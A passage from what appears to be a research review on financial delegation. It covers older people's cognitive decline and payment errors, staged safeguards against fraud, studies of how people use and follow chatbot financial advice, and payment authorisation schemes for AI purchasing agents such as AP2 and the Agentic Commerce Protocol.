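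One measure involved credit cards that charged a low rate on balances transferred from another card but a high rate on new purchases. Payments went towards the low-rate debt first, so the best strategy was to buy nothing with the new card. About a third of customers did this from the start, and slightly more than a third never worked it out. The youngest and oldest were the most likely to miss it.

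Another measure was the interest rate on loans secured against a home. Borrowers estimated their home's value, and a wrong estimate could put them in the wrong price category, which added an average of 1.25 percentage points to the rate. Borrowers aged 70 were 16 percentage points more likely to make this mistake than those aged 50, and their rates were 0.36 points higher. Among borrowers who avoided the mistake, the difference was only 0.08 points. Software that looked up the home's value could therefore have removed most of the age gap.

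These comparisons use different people at each age, so they don't measure how any one person changes. Agarwal and colleagues think that experience grows with age while analytical ability declines, which would explain why 20-year-olds also did badly. Dementia can explain little of the difference at 70, since it affects only about 3% of North Americans aged 70 to 74. It affects 30% of those aged 85 and over, and about half of people in their eighties have either dementia or a milder impairment.

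### Missed payments before a diagnosis

In *Financial Presentation of Alzheimer Disease and Related Dementias*, Nicholas, Langa and colleagues (2020) linked credit reports from 1999 to 2018 with claims from Medicare, the US health insurance system for older people. They studied 81,364 people who lived alone, and so had no spouse to take over the bills. Of these, 27,302 received a dementia diagnosis.

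Nicholas and colleagues found that six years before diagnosis, 7.7% of people who would develop dementia were at least 30 days late on a payment, compared with 7.3% of similar people who were never diagnosed. Just after diagnosis, the figures were 7.9% and 6.9%. Low credit scores became more common two and a half years before diagnosis. The researchers found no such rise before a diagnosis of arthritis, glaucoma or a hip fracture, so poor health in general is an unlikely explanation.

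*The financial consequences of undiagnosed memory disorders* (Gresenz, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) studied 2.4 million people, including couples, and matched their credit and medical records by Social Security number. Nicholas and colleagues had matched records by birth date and neighbourhood, which can link the wrong people and hide part of an effect.

The larger study found more late payments in every quarter of the seven years before diagnosis. One year before diagnosis, the chance of a late payment was 1.5 percentage points higher than normal, an increase of nearly 20%. Among people living alone, the effects before diagnosis were two to three times as large as in the earlier study. Living with a partner partly protected people.

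Gresenz and colleagues suggest that people forget payments, spend differently and struggle to restart interrupted automatic payments. Their study is the better guide to the size of the problem, although it uses credit reports, which don't show money that people lose from their savings.

### People who don't notice their decline

The older people who most need to delegate their financial decisions may not know it. *Are Older People Aware of Their Cognitive Decline?* (Mazzonna and Peracchi, 2024) studied 16,270 Americans aged 50 to 80 who handled their household's finances. Every two years, an interviewer read them ten words and asked them to recall the list immediately and again a few minutes later. The study counted a drop of at least 20% in the combined score as a severe memory loss. In 77% of these cases, the person said their memory was the same as two years earlier, or better.

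This figure may overstate how many people miss a real decline, because a bad day can also lower a test score. Among people with a severe loss, 23% said their memory had got worse, compared with 20% among those without one. Either people judge their own memory poorly, or the test measures it poorly, or both.

The wealth data suggest that at least some of the unnoticed memory losses were real. Over two years, people who were unaware of a memory loss did about $31,000 worse than similar people without one, and about $26,000 worse than people who had noticed theirs. The gap between the aware and the unaware was clear only in the richest quarter of households, and the financial losses were much larger among people who had been active in the stock market. Memory loss had no clear effect on a household's wealth when the person affected did not manage its money. The survey data cannot be used to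 determine how much of the money was lost to bad investments and how much to fraud.

Some older people with early memory loss notice that it is affecting their financial decisions, but this awareness is evidently not always enough to stop them from overspending. Flores, Hall and Lichtenberg (2025), in *Subjective Cognitive Decline and Excessive Spending in WALLET study participants*, examined a year of bank statements from 83 such people. Overspending was more common among the 25 who reported this effect than among the other 58.

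Feedback might help people who are unaware that their memory is poor. Mazzonna, Orsenigo and Peracchi (2026), in *Cognitive Decline and Financial Decision-Making*, surveyed about 3,000 members of an American investors' association, most of them wealthy men. They classed people as unaware if they rated their memory as very good or excellent but recognised at most five of eight words. Some participants, chosen at random, then saw their score.

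Participants said what they would do if they began to decline. Seeing the score raised the share of unaware people who would get professional help by 19 percentage points more than it did among everyone else, and the share who would reduce investment risk by 18 points more. A general message about memory loss and money had no clear effect. Only about 260 people counted as unaware, and they were split across four groups, so the true effects could be much smaller.

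Older people rarely hand over their finances, even when they notice a problem with their memory. In national survey data, Mazzonna and colleagues found that married people who were aware of a severe memory loss became only 1.2 percentage points more likely to pass the household finances to their spouse. The increase was about 0.5 points for those who were unaware of their memory loss.

### When people want to hand over control

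*Cognitive Decline, Limited Awareness, Imperfect Agency, and Financial Well-being* (Ameriks, Caplin and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 2,489 Vanguard clients, who were 74 on average and richer than most Americans their age. The survey asked when they would want to hand over control of their finances if their minds began to fail. Only 8% wanted to do so at the first sign of decline, and another 8% wanted to wait until they could no longer manage at all. The other 84% chose a point in between.

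Seventy percent of clients said a child or child-in-law would probably take over their finances if they had outlived their partner, while 10% named a sibling and 9% a trustee or institution. Most were confident in this person, and 87% rated them excellent or very good at putting the client's interests first.

They were less confident about the timing. On average, they saw a 35% chance of handing over too late and a 24% chance of handing over too early. They worried most about not noticing their own decline and about refusing to give up control. Clients who were more concerned about a late transfer said they would need, on average, 18% more wealth to make up for one.

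Ameriks and colleagues used such answers to estimate what share of their wealth people would pay in advance to guarantee the right timing:

Share of wealth = (*c* × *d* × *t* × *m*) ÷ (1 − *d* + *d* × *m*)

Here *c* is the cost of bad timing as a share of wealth, *d* is the chance of decline, *t* is the chance of bad timing if decline occurs, and *m* is how much an extra dollar is worth to someone in decline compared with someone who is well. If the dollar is worth the same to both, *m* is 1. With a cost of 18%, a 29% chance of decline and a 35% chance of bad timing, the result is then 0.18 × 0.29 × 0.35, or about 1.8% of wealth. For someone with $1 million, that is about $18,000.

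About 45% of clients would pay nothing, while a quarter would pay more than $50,000. The question was hard to answer, and more than 10% of those asked about a late transfer gave answers implying that it would benefit them. The survey did not offer software as a possible manager, so it shows demand for a well-timed transfer but does not measure demand for automation.

### Who can lift the limits

PLANSPONSOR's *Dementia's Financial Toll* separates costs that are hard to prevent, such as medical care and lost income, from losses caused by mismanagement, harmful new spending patterns and fraud. Automated tools can help only with these losses. Their usefulness depends heavily on who can switch them off, because a person who can remove a safeguard without anyone else's approval can also remove it at a fraudster's request.

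| Tool | Who usually sets the limits | Who can usually lift them |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic bills and pension withdrawals | Account holder | Account holder |
| Restricted card | Relative or other person managing the card | The same person |
| Monitoring with alerts | Account holder and provider | Account holder |
| Robo-managed drawdown | Client, by accepting a plan | Client |
| AI assistant | Whoever connects it to the account | Whoever controls the account |

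With automatic bill payments, the account holder authorises each company once, and the bank then pays on the due date. Scheduled pension withdrawals can keep enough money in the account. Together they prevent forgotten payments until a card expires or the balance runs out, when someone has to notice and fix the problem. They don't control other spending, and automatic payments can continue for a subscription nobody uses.

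A restricted card gives the older person some money to spend freely. A daughter might add $150 a week to her father's card and block cash withdrawals and purchases from certain kinds of seller. A fraudster who gets the card can take only what is on it, but the card offers little protection if the father can still send money from his main savings account.

Monitoring software looks for unusual transactions or missed bills and alerts a trusted person, who can usually see the problem but not move money. This gives that person less power than managing a card does. However, an alert may arrive after the money has gone, and it is useful only if the person reads it.

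In robo-managed drawdown, software sells investments to pay the client a regular income. An annual withdrawal rate of 4% on savings of $300,000 provides $1,000 a month. If the client withdraws $60,000 for a fraudulent scheme, the software can cut the income to $800 a month, but it normally can't block the withdrawal.

Agarwal and colleagues discuss a stricter arrangement without endorsing it. At age 59½, half of each retirement account would move into a "safe harbor" with a short list of low-cost investments and a maximum withdrawal rate. The client could not lift that limit, so it would protect people who never notice their decline. It would also restrict everyone else, including people who need the money early for good reasons.

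An AI assistant could explain a confusing letter, spot a duplicate charge or point out that someone has given to the same charity four times in a month. If it can also make payments, it needs firm limits, because a fraudster can coach the owner on what to ask it for. A sensible design would let the owner lower the assistant's spending limit at any time but require a second person's consent to raise it.

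### Authority that widens in stages

Since most people want to hand over control partway through their decline, it makes sense to transfer it gradually. Consider a hypothetical 72-year-old widow with $400,000 in savings, a daughter and a son. While she is well, she agrees to the following plan with her bank and her children:

1. **From the start:** Her bills are automatic, and a robo-advisor pays her $1,300 a month. Her daughter gets an alert if a bill goes unpaid or more than $2,000 leaves the account in a month, but cannot move money.
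2. **After two missed bills in six months, or a sharp fall on a yearly memory test:** Payments that would take the monthly total above $2,000 wait three days, and her daughter can extend the wait to two weeks.
3. **After a doctor confirms a decline:** Payments to new recipients need the daughter's approval. The mother keeps a card with $200 a week to spend as she likes.
4. **When she can no longer manage:** The daughter takes over, and the son receives every statement.

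The mother can move to a stricter stage whenever she wants. To move back, she needs a doctor to confirm that she is capable, and she must wait 30 days. Neither child can move her to a stricter stage without the agreed evidence.

If a caller persuades her in the second stage to send $15,000 to a "safe account", the payment is held for three days, which gives her daughter time to talk to her. If the caller instead asks for ten payments of $1,500, the second is held because it takes the monthly total over the limit.

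A mistake in timing does less harm under this plan than under a single handover. If the second stage begins a year too early, she has to wait for some large payments but still runs her own finances, and the same delay gives her some protection if the third stage begins a year too late.

Agarwal and colleagues describe a legal version in which everyone would make a financial plan before turning 70. From 75, a professional or relative with a legal duty to act in the person's interests would have to approve large transactions. The default threshold for approval would be 50% of the person's wealth at 75, falling to 1% by 110. If the threshold fell by the same amount each year, the widow could send $144,000 without approval at 85. That threshold is far too high to stop most frauds, though people could choose a lower one when they made the plan.

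A power of attorney, the usual legal tool, authorises a chosen person to act for someone else. A durable one remains valid after the older person loses capacity, and a "springing" one takes effect only when a specified event occurs, such as a doctor finding that the person has lost capacity. Powers of attorney cover tasks that account software can't handle, such as selling a house or dealing with a pension office.

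But a power of attorney generally doesn't stop the older person from spending. The daughter could use one to pay her mother's bills while her mother sent the savings to a fraudster. The widow would be wise to have both a power of attorney and the staged plan, which closes that gap for the accounts it covers if the bank agrees to enforce it.

### Evidence that tools prevent losses

The most direct field evidence comes from Minnesota, where financial institutions can hold a transaction for three weeks if they believe an older customer is the victim of fraud or abuse. Customers can't lift these holds themselves. *Financial Autonomy Versus Financial Safety* (DeLiema, 2025) reports that referrals for such holds led to 638 investigations in 2024, twice as many as in 2022. Institutions placed holds in 19% of these cases, or about 120, and protected $8 million. That is roughly $66,000 per hold if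 all of the money relates to 2024.

This suggests that holds can stop large losses, but the true saving may be smaller. Some customers may have sent the money after the hold ended or lost it to another fraud, and others might have changed their minds without a hold. Comparing these customers with similar ones whose payments went through would give a better estimate.

Evidence for monitoring is at an earlier stage. Wild, Marcoe and colleagues (2020), in *Aging and Financial Capacity*, enrolled 73 people, aged 77 on average, in a year-long programme that tracked their accounts and sent alerts about irregular transactions. They were testing whether this was feasible and might reveal early cognitive decline, not whether the alerts saved money.

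Help from a person may also be useful, at least after a loss. Hall and Lichtenberg (2025), in *Successful Aging Thru Financial Empowerment (SAFE)*, report that 115 older victims of financial exploitation felt significantly less stressed six months after starting free financial coaching. Coaching may not have caused the improvement, since stress often fades with time, and the result does not show whether coaching prevented further losses.

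The arguments for restricted cards, automated drawdown and AI assistants are based on how these tools work, so they deserve less weight than measurements of money saved. A good trial would offer a tool to a random selection of a bank's older customers and compare their total losses over several years with those of customers who weren't offered it. The trial would have to include everyone who received the offer, even those who refused, because people who accept are probably more aware of their risks.

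### Autonomy, abuse and false alarms

Adults are entitled to spend money in ways their children dislike, and restrictions based on age alone would affect many people who have no impairment. Arranging spending limits in advance partly addresses this, since people choose their own restrictions while they are well. But a widow who agreed to a plan at 72 may sincerely want to support a new partner at 80, and her daughter may see that as exploitation. The plan therefore needs to give her a way to prove that she is still capable, and to leave her some money that only she controls.

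Giving relatives more power is also risky. Agarwal and colleagues point out that relatives usually expect to inherit what is left, so they are often poorly placed to supervise spending. A son might block his mother's spending on home care to preserve his inheritance, or take the money himself. The confidence that Ameriks and colleagues found among Vanguard clients is only modestly reassuring, because people rarely choose someone they expect to cheat them.

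Software can reduce this risk by letting one relative receive alerts without being able to move money, and by letting a second person see everything the first one does. Families with only one available relative may need to hire a professional, whose fees are hard to justify when the older person's savings are small.

False alarms are hard to avoid because most people who miss a payment don't have dementia. Suppose a bank has 1,000 older customers, 50 of whom will be diagnosed with dementia in a year's time. Based on figures from Gresenz and colleagues, about 9.2% of those 50 would be late on a payment, compared with 7.7% of the rest. An alert for every late payment would flag about five people who are close to a diagnosis and 73 who aren't.

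Software that tracks changes in each person's habits might do better, but it would still make many mistakes, so the first response should be mild, such as a reminder to the customer, who may simply have forgotten a bill. A call to the daughter can wait for a second warning sign, unless a large payment is about to leave the account.

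## Asking chatbots about money

Robo-advisors, trading bots and automatic bill payments each do one kind of job. A general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini will discuss any financial decision, from a disputed charge to a retirement plan, but the user has usually had to act on the answer.

### What people ask for

*From Information to Delegation* (Bilal, Giovagnini and colleagues, 2026) analysed the ChatGPT and Gemini histories of 2,499 people in the United States and 3,805 in India. These users wrote about 1.5 million prompts between August and October 2025.

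The researchers split long sessions into single-topic conversations and trained software to find the ones about financial services. Half of the US users and 44% of the Indian users had at least one such conversation. Finance made up only about 5% of US conversations and 6% of Indian ones. Many people therefore ask about money, but not often.

A second program sorted the financial conversations by what the user wanted from the AI:

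| Role of the AI | Example of a request | US conversations | Indian conversations | US users | Indian users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | "How does compound interest work?" | 63.5% | 72.1% | 43.3% | 39.7% |
| Shape a decision | "Should I refinance?" | 58.6% | 49.7% | 39.5% | 32.9% |
| Act | "Cancel my Ocado subscription" | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

The shares of conversations add up to more than 100% because one conversation can include several kinds of request.

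Users most often asked for a specific fact, which they did in about 40% of financial conversations in both the US and India. They asked for help with a problem, such as a double charge or suspected fraud, in 28% of US conversations and 20% of Indian ones. About a fifth of users in each country asked the AI to recommend the best product or strategy for them, most often an investment.

Requests to act were extremely rare. Based on the reported percentages, there were about 45 among some 14,900 financial conversations in the United States and 13 among some 13,400 in India. Bilal and colleagues report that almost all were instructions for budgeting and tracking. Requests that let the AI choose the transaction, such as "Invest my money in the best option", rounded to 0.0% in both countries.

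### How far to trust the logs

These figures record actual use, but the users were volunteers paid for their chat histories, and people who guard their financial details closely probably didn't take part. The sample was also young, with people aged 18 to 34 making up 58% of the US users and 89% of the Indian ones. Three-quarters of the Indian users were men.

The timing matters more, because most chatbots could not move money in 2025, and checkout inside ChatGPT arrived only at the end of September. Someone who knows that a chatbot can't make a transfer has no reason to ask for one. The figures are therefore poor evidence that people would refuse to let a chatbot act for them, though they are a good baseline for later studies.

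The program that sorted the requests was also trained on few real examples of requests to act, so the researchers added 600 conversations written by an AI model. These made up between 82% and 96% of the training examples for the three kinds of action. In testing, the program scored about 71 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed requests and false alarms.

It may therefore have missed real requests that were worded differently from the artificial ones. But even if it found only one in five, the true US share would be just 1.5%. Such requests therefore seem to have been rare, though the exact percentages are unreliable.

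*AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) found that 48% of about 1,000 US adults surveyed had used an AI tool for financial advice or information in the past three months. This roughly matches the figure from the logs, whereas surveys of voice shopping gave much higher figures than Amazon's leaked records. The match is partly a coincidence, because the logs cover only chatbot users and count any conversation about a financial product.

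### What the advice would do

Choukhmane and colleagues also asked each person to write three prompts: one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend and one asking how to invest. The descriptions averaged 43 words and the other two prompts averaged 27 words each. Only about a third of the descriptions gave any dollar amount.

The researchers then simulated 1,000 people who followed an AI's advice every year from age 22. Each year, a simulated person was assigned a prompt to the AI written by someone of similar age, income and employment status, with the numbers updated to fit the simulated person. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, answered in up to 200 words. A smaller model turned the answer into dollar amounts, and the simulation added random changes in pay, employment and investment returns.

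The advice would improve on what many people do now. A third of the survey respondents owned no stocks, and more than a fifth of every age group had less than $10,000 in financial savings. In the simulation, nearly everyone owned stocks, mostly through diversified funds, and had at least $10,000 by age 30. Following the advice just once would raise the share of people who own stocks by only 5 to 10 percentage points.

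The advice also had some consistent faults. When simulated people lost their jobs and about half their income, the AI had them cut their spending by a similar percentage, even if they had plenty of savings. Over 98% of the withdrawals it recommended in retirement were at or below 4% of savings, a common rule of thumb. A standard economic model can explain this much saving only by assuming that people value spending next year about 3% more than spending today, but most people would rather spend today.

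Some of this saving may come from the study's method. In one example, a 26-year-old with an income of $68,810 wants to go out more without harming their savings. The AI suggests putting $300 to $600 a month into a separate spending account labelled "FUN". The second model then records $5,400 of new savings in bonds, which equals twelve months at the midpoint of $450, so it seems to have counted the fun money as savings. This probably doesn't explain the main results, because Choukhmane and colleagues got similar advice when they skipped the translation step.

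The AI also rarely told people to rebalance. It advised them where to put new savings and mostly let their existing investments drift with the market. The researchers' more detailed prompt improved the advice on spending but did not fix this. A robo-advisor rebalances automatically, so someone who replaces one with a chatbot loses a useful service and may not notice.

### Products and assumptions the user didn't ask for

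Chatbots often answer general questions by naming a product. High-yield savings accounts appeared in 59% of the AI's answers but only 3.5% of respondents' prompts. Treasury securities appeared in 40% of answers and 1% of prompts. Investment products from Vanguard appeared in 7% of answers, although fewer than 3% of respondents had named any specific fund or share.

Most of these suggestions are sensible, and nothing in the study indicates that a company paid for them. But if developers began to earn commissions, they would have the same conflict of interest as a shop's salesperson when their chatbots bring up products unprompted.

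The AI also recommended a larger share in stocks in response to men's prompts than to women's. To find out why, the researchers added labels such as "I am a man" to prompts that didn't reveal the writer's sex. About two-thirds of the gap came from differences in what men and women wrote, and one-third from the AI giving different advice when only the label changed. According to a summary by MIT Sloan, the business school where Choukhmane works, such differences in investment advice would leave women with roughly $50,000 less at age 60, or about 4% of their wealth. Labels for race made almost no difference.

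All of these results depend on people doing what the AI recommends. Choukhmane and colleagues say they measured the effect of following advice, which may be very different from the effect of receiving it.

### How closely people follow the advice

*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 400 South Korean employees aged 35 to 55. All had workplace pensions in which they chose the investments and bore the risk. Each participant divided an imaginary pension among 11 products, saw a portfolio recommended by an AI, and could then revise their choices. They received a bonus of 500 to 30,000 won (up to about $22), based on the simulated performance of their final portfolio.

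Participants saw one of two recommendations, chosen at random. The aggressive one came from GPT-4 Turbo and put 30% into a single very risky product. The conservative one came from GPT-4o and put 40% into the two safest products. Both models were among OpenAI's best when the experiment took place in spring 2024, and both received the same information. Participants knew that an AI had made the recommendation but not which model.

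To measure how much the advice mattered, the researchers placed every portfolio on a scale between the two recommendations. Let *A* be the list of 11 percentages in the aggressive recommendation, *C* the list in the conservative one and *P* the participant's own list. Then:

Position = [(*A* − *C*) · (*P* − *C*)] ÷ [(*A* − *C*) · (*A* − *C*)]

The dot means multiplying the two entries for each product and adding up the results. The conservative portfolio scores 0 and the aggressive one scores 1. The two groups' average scores would differ by 1 if everybody copied the AI and by 0 if everybody ignored it.

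After adjusting for where people started, each percentage point of difference between recommendations actually changed final portfolios by an average of 0.37 points. For example, the aggressive recommendation put 25 percentage points more into the riskiest of its chosen products than the conservative one did. At the average rate, about 9 of those points would show up in people's final portfolios.

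| Aggressive minus conservative | In the recommendations | In people's final portfolios |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly return | 3.1 points | 1.2 points |
| Volatility | 6.3 points | 2.1 points |
| Share in high-risk products | 40 points | 14 points |
| Number of products held | −3 | −0.8 |
| Sharpe ratio | −0.07 | 0.01 (not significant) |

The choice of AI therefore changed how much risk people took but made no clear difference to the return they could expect per unit of risk.

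Four out of five participants revised their portfolios. Of those who did, 95% moved towards the recommendation, and on average they went about halfway. A short explanation of the AI's reasoning had no clear effect.

Some people followed the AI's recommendation less because they overrated their own portfolios. When asked afterwards, 27% said their original portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the AI's, but this was true of only 3%. Those who were wrong moved 14% of the way to the recommendation, compared with 26% for everyone else. However, they may have formed this opinion after deciding, to justify ignoring the advice.

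Going halfway toward the AI's recommendation may not be a reasonable compromise, because the recommendation wasn't personal. The AI had only the participants' age range, 35 to 55, and everyone in a group saw the same portfolio, however they felt about risk. The models also gave inconsistent answers. Choi and colleagues asked each model the same question 100 times and used its most common answer, which GPT-4 Turbo gave 32 times and GPT-4o only 16 times. A person who asked once would probably have received a different portfolio from the one used in the study.

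The experiment may overstate how much people follow a chatbot in real life, because the recommendation appeared next to the boxes where participants entered their choices. Real savers have to find the right page of their pension provider's website first. The pension was also imaginary. Because everyone received advice, the study can't show whether people did better with it than they would have by thinking again.

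### When a banker has the final say

People may follow an AI more closely if a human has checked its advice. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) tested this at two branches of a large German savings bank in autumn 2021. The AI was a program that predicted whether personal loans would default, so the results may not fully apply to chatbots.

First, 27 bankers assessed a set of loans, saw the AI's risk ratings and gave their final advice. Then 130 customers decided whether to invest €100 in each of ten loans, received advice and decided again. One group got the AI's advice, and another got the most common advice from bankers who had used the AI. A third group also got the bankers' advice, but without learning that an AI was involved. At least a tenth of the customers would be paid the outcome of one of their decisions.

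Customers were 15.5 percentage points more likely to follow the advice when a banker had the final say. Even for the four loans on which the AI and the bankers gave identical advice, customers followed it 79% of the time with a banker and 68% without.

The bankers did not make the advice measurably more accurate, as both sets of recommendations were right about seven of the ten loans. Customers followed the bankers about as closely when they didn't know about the AI, so they don't seem to have valued the combination of human and machine. Yang and colleagues conclude from this and a further online experiment that a human mainly provides emotional reassurance, especially for risky investments.

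The reassurance was useful in this case because customers who relied more on the advice earned more, but it would be just as persuasive if the advice were bad. The comparison is imperfect because the groups also read different descriptions of their adviser, and people who visit a bank branch may favor bankers more than most people do. Still, it suggests that the label "checked by a human" predicts how people will respond to advice better than it predicts the quality of the advice.

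### Mathematical proof as a reason to trust

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program meets a stated requirement for every possible input, which is a much stronger guarantee than a banker's approval. It could prove that a robo-advisor will never give a high-risk portfolio to a client who dislikes risk, but it can't prove that the advisor's portfolios will make money.

In *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people in a German-language online survey to imagine inheriting €100,000 and say how much they would let an adviser invest for them. The adviser was a robo-advisor with no quality assurance, one certified by a well-known testing agency, one that was formally verified, or a certified human.

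| Adviser | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average amount | Median amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robo-advisor, no assurance | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| Robo-advisor, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| Robo-advisor, verified | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Verification did not increase trust. The median amount delegated was €15,000 higher with the verified robo-advisor than with the others, but the differences among the three robo-advisors could easily be due to chance (p = 0.54), and nobody invested real money. The study therefore doesn't establish that verification changes how much people delegate. Participants did say they had a clearer idea of how the verified robo-advisor worked, although few could have checked the proof.

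The researchers then told participants that the adviser had either gained 10% a year or lost 3% a year over five years. Participants rated the adviser's dependability at 4.9 on a seven-point scale after a gain and 3.4 after a loss, although they had read that market conditions were partly responsible. As in the Mannheim experiment with fund managers, people relied more on results than on better evidence of quality.

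### Is following advice a form of delegation?

Bilal and colleagues conclude that chatbots support people's judgement and leave the final decision with them. This is formally true, since the user has to open the account or place the trade. But the logs contain only the conversations, so researchers can't tell from them whether someone who asked for the best mortgage compared the chatbot's suggestion with others or simply applied for it.

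A person who follows a chatbot's answer about money without checking it has delegated the decision and only carries it out, like an investor who approves every proposed trade with one click.

By this standard, people also delegate to newspaper columns and relatives to some extent. But a chatbot responds to the person's own situation and can name an amount and a product, which leaves much less for the person to decide.

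A practical test of whether people have delegated a decision to a chatbot is whether they would have acted differently if its answer had been different. The pension experiment comes close to measuring this. Its result was 0.37, where 0 would mean that the AI had no influence and 1 that it had in effect chosen the portfolios, which suggests that people delegated part of the decision. The measure is rough, because people who examine the advice and find it convincing will also change their portfolios. The German bank customers are better evidence of unexamined trust, since some of them followed identical advice only when it came from a banker.

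How much people delegate to chatbots probably depends on how easily they can check the answers. The interest rate on a savings account is easy to look up, but it is much harder to check whether 60% is the right share to hold in stocks, especially for someone who needed advice in the first place. People are therefore likely to rely most on unchecked advice when making their most important financial decisions.

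Asking a chatbot is still safer in some ways than giving software full discretion. The person has to act on each recommendation, so a bad one can't empty an account on its own, and the delay gives them a chance to reconsider.

In the US sample, 0.8% of users asked a chatbot to carry out a financial task, while nearly 40% asked for help with a decision. An unknown fraction of that 40% followed the chatbot's advice without checking it, so the share of requests to act is a poor measure of how much financial judgement people hand over. Estimating that fraction would require matching people's conversations with their bank and investment records, with their consent, to see what they did next.

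## Purchasing agents and how they are given authority to pay

Someone who asks a chatbot what to buy still has to make the purchase. A purchasing agent can do that for them, so the customer, the shop and the bank all need a way to know what the agent may spend. Since 2025, technology and payment companies have published several sets of technical rules for this.

### One purchase from start to finish

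Suppose a customer asks an agent to buy black walking shoes in size 8 for at most $100, including tax and delivery. The purchase has up to seven stages:

1. **Instruction:** The agent turns the request into conditions such as a colour, a size and a maximum price.
2. **Search:** It compares products and picks a pair of shoes and a shop.
3. **Basket:** The shop confirms that it has the shoes and works out the total, which is $94.
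4. **Permission:** The customer approves this basket, or has already approved any purchase that meets the conditions.
5. **Payment credential:** The agent obtains a token, a substitute for the card number that works only under certain conditions, and passes it to the shop.
6. **Receipt:** The shop confirms the order and records what it sold.
7. **Dispute:** If something goes wrong, the customer asks the shop for a refund or asks the bank to reverse the payment, which is called a chargeback.

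Mistakes in the instruction and search stages are the hardest to catch, because the later checks mostly don't test whether the agent chose the right product. If the customer meant a British size 8 and the agent ordered an American size 8, the shoes wouldn't fit, even though the basket, payment and receipt would all be in order.

### How the customer's permission becomes a record

OpenAI and the payment company Stripe developed the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which sets out how a chatbot and a shop exchange order and payment details. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* represents the customer's permission as an "allowance" that specifies a maximum amount, a shop, a checkout session and an expiry time. ChatGPT sends the card details and the allowance to the shop's payment provider and gets back a token, which it forwards to the shop.

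The allowance for the shoes would cover $94 for this basket at this shop and expire after perhaps 15 minutes. The shop could not use the token to take $120 or to charge the customer again next month. The Agentic Commerce Protocol supports only one-time allowances, according to its reference page *Delegate payment*, so a customer cannot use one to let an agent spend $25 on groceries every week.

Google's AP2 can represent that kind of standing permission. More than 60 firms supported its launch, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The AP2 specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides the customer's permission into two digitally signed "mandates". The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the shop verifies it. The payment mandate covers how the agent may pay, and the companies that handle the payment verify it.

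A customer who is present sees the final basket and signs both mandates on a "trusted surface", a screen that must run on ordinary code rather than a language model. The specification treats the agent as a potential attacker, so it does not let the agent display what customers are signing.

A customer who wants the agent to buy on its own signs "open" mandates that list conditions. The agent later chooses a basket, fills in the details and signs with its own key. The shop and the payment companies then check the purchase against the conditions. AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the available payment conditions, including an amount range for each payment, a total budget, a maximum number of payments, allowed payees and allowed dates. The checkout mandate can also restrict which products the agent buys.

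In one of the document's examples, the customer allows a payment of up to $200 to one shop within an hour. Thirteen seconds later, the agent spends $199. The purchase is valid, but the mandate gives the agent no reason to look for a lower price.

The draft is also inconsistent about units. It defines the range for a payment in cents, but one example gives a maximum of 100.50, which makes sense only in dollars. A developer who confused the two could set a limit 100 times too high.

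The card networks have their own schemes. With Visa, the customer adds a card, proves their identity to the bank that issued it and creates a passkey, a login tied to their own device. Once they have chosen what to buy, they confirm the purchase with the passkey. Visa gives the agent a credential for that amount and shop, then checks that the shop's payment request matches it. Agents also have to register with Visa so that it can verify their digital signatures.

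Mastercard developed its version, Verifiable Intent, with Google. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) describes it as a tamper-resistant record that links the cardholder, their instructions and the agent's dealings with the shop. Each party sees only the parts it needs. According to the project's technical description in Ecosyste.ms' *Verifiable Intent*, software can enforce numerical limits, while descriptive fields only provide context. For example, software can stop a $120 payment that is over the limit, but it cannot check whether a pair of shoes is comfortable.

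| Scheme | Limits the record can hold | Can the agent buy later without asking again? |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | Amount, shop, checkout session, expiry | No, each allowance covers one checkout |
| AP2 | Amount, total budget, frequency, shops, products, dates | Yes, within the signed conditions |
| Visa | Amount and shop | Not in Visa's example, where the customer confirms with a passkey |
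| Mastercard's Verifiable Intent | Amount, products, shops | Yes, but the shop can decide to ask for confirmation |

These records are good evidence of what the customer signed but weaker evidence of what the customer wanted, because in AP2 the agent drafts the mandate from the conversation. If the agent writes down the wrong size, the customer has to catch the mistake before signing.

### What a spending limit can and cannot do

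Suppose a customer lets an agent make up to 12 purchases a month, with a cap of $25 on each. If *n* is the number of purchases, *c* the cap and *p* the share of purchases that are wholly wasted, then:

Most the agent can spend = *n* × *c* = 12 × $25 = $300

Expected loss ≤ *p* × *n* × *c* = 3% × $300 = $9

The expected loss is at most $9 because some purchases will cost less than $25 and the customer may be able to return others.

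That average can describe very different risks. If each purchase has its own independent 3% chance of going wrong, the customer has a 31% chance of at least one wasted purchase in a month, but almost no chance of losing the whole $300. If the risk instead comes from a single error that would spoil every purchase, such as an old delivery address, the customer has a 3% chance of losing the whole $300 and otherwise loses nothing. The expected loss is $9 in both cases. A total budget of $100 a month would reduce the largest possible loss from $300 to $100.

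A budget works only if someone keeps a running total of spending. AP2 requires this for each mandate, but a customer who gives two agents separate budgets of $300 has still put $600 at risk. A limit is also more reliable when the payment provider enforces it, because the provider can refuse a $26 charge even if the agent misreads or ignores a chat instruction to stay under $25.

An agent can stay within every limit and still buy the wrong thing or pay too much for the right one. If it overpays by $1 on each of 12 purchases a month, the customer loses $12, which is more than the expected monthly loss from wasted purchases. An agent can also make a $20 subscription payment under a $25 cap, even if the 12-month contract commits the customer to $240. A one-time token would stop the shop from collecting the later payments automatically, but the customer might still owe the money.

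An approval step can catch some of these mistakes, at the cost of the customer's time. Let *a* be the value of the time each approval takes and *q* the share of mistakes that the customer would notice. If a mistake wastes the full price, asking is worthwhile when:

Price > *a* ÷ (*p* × *q*)

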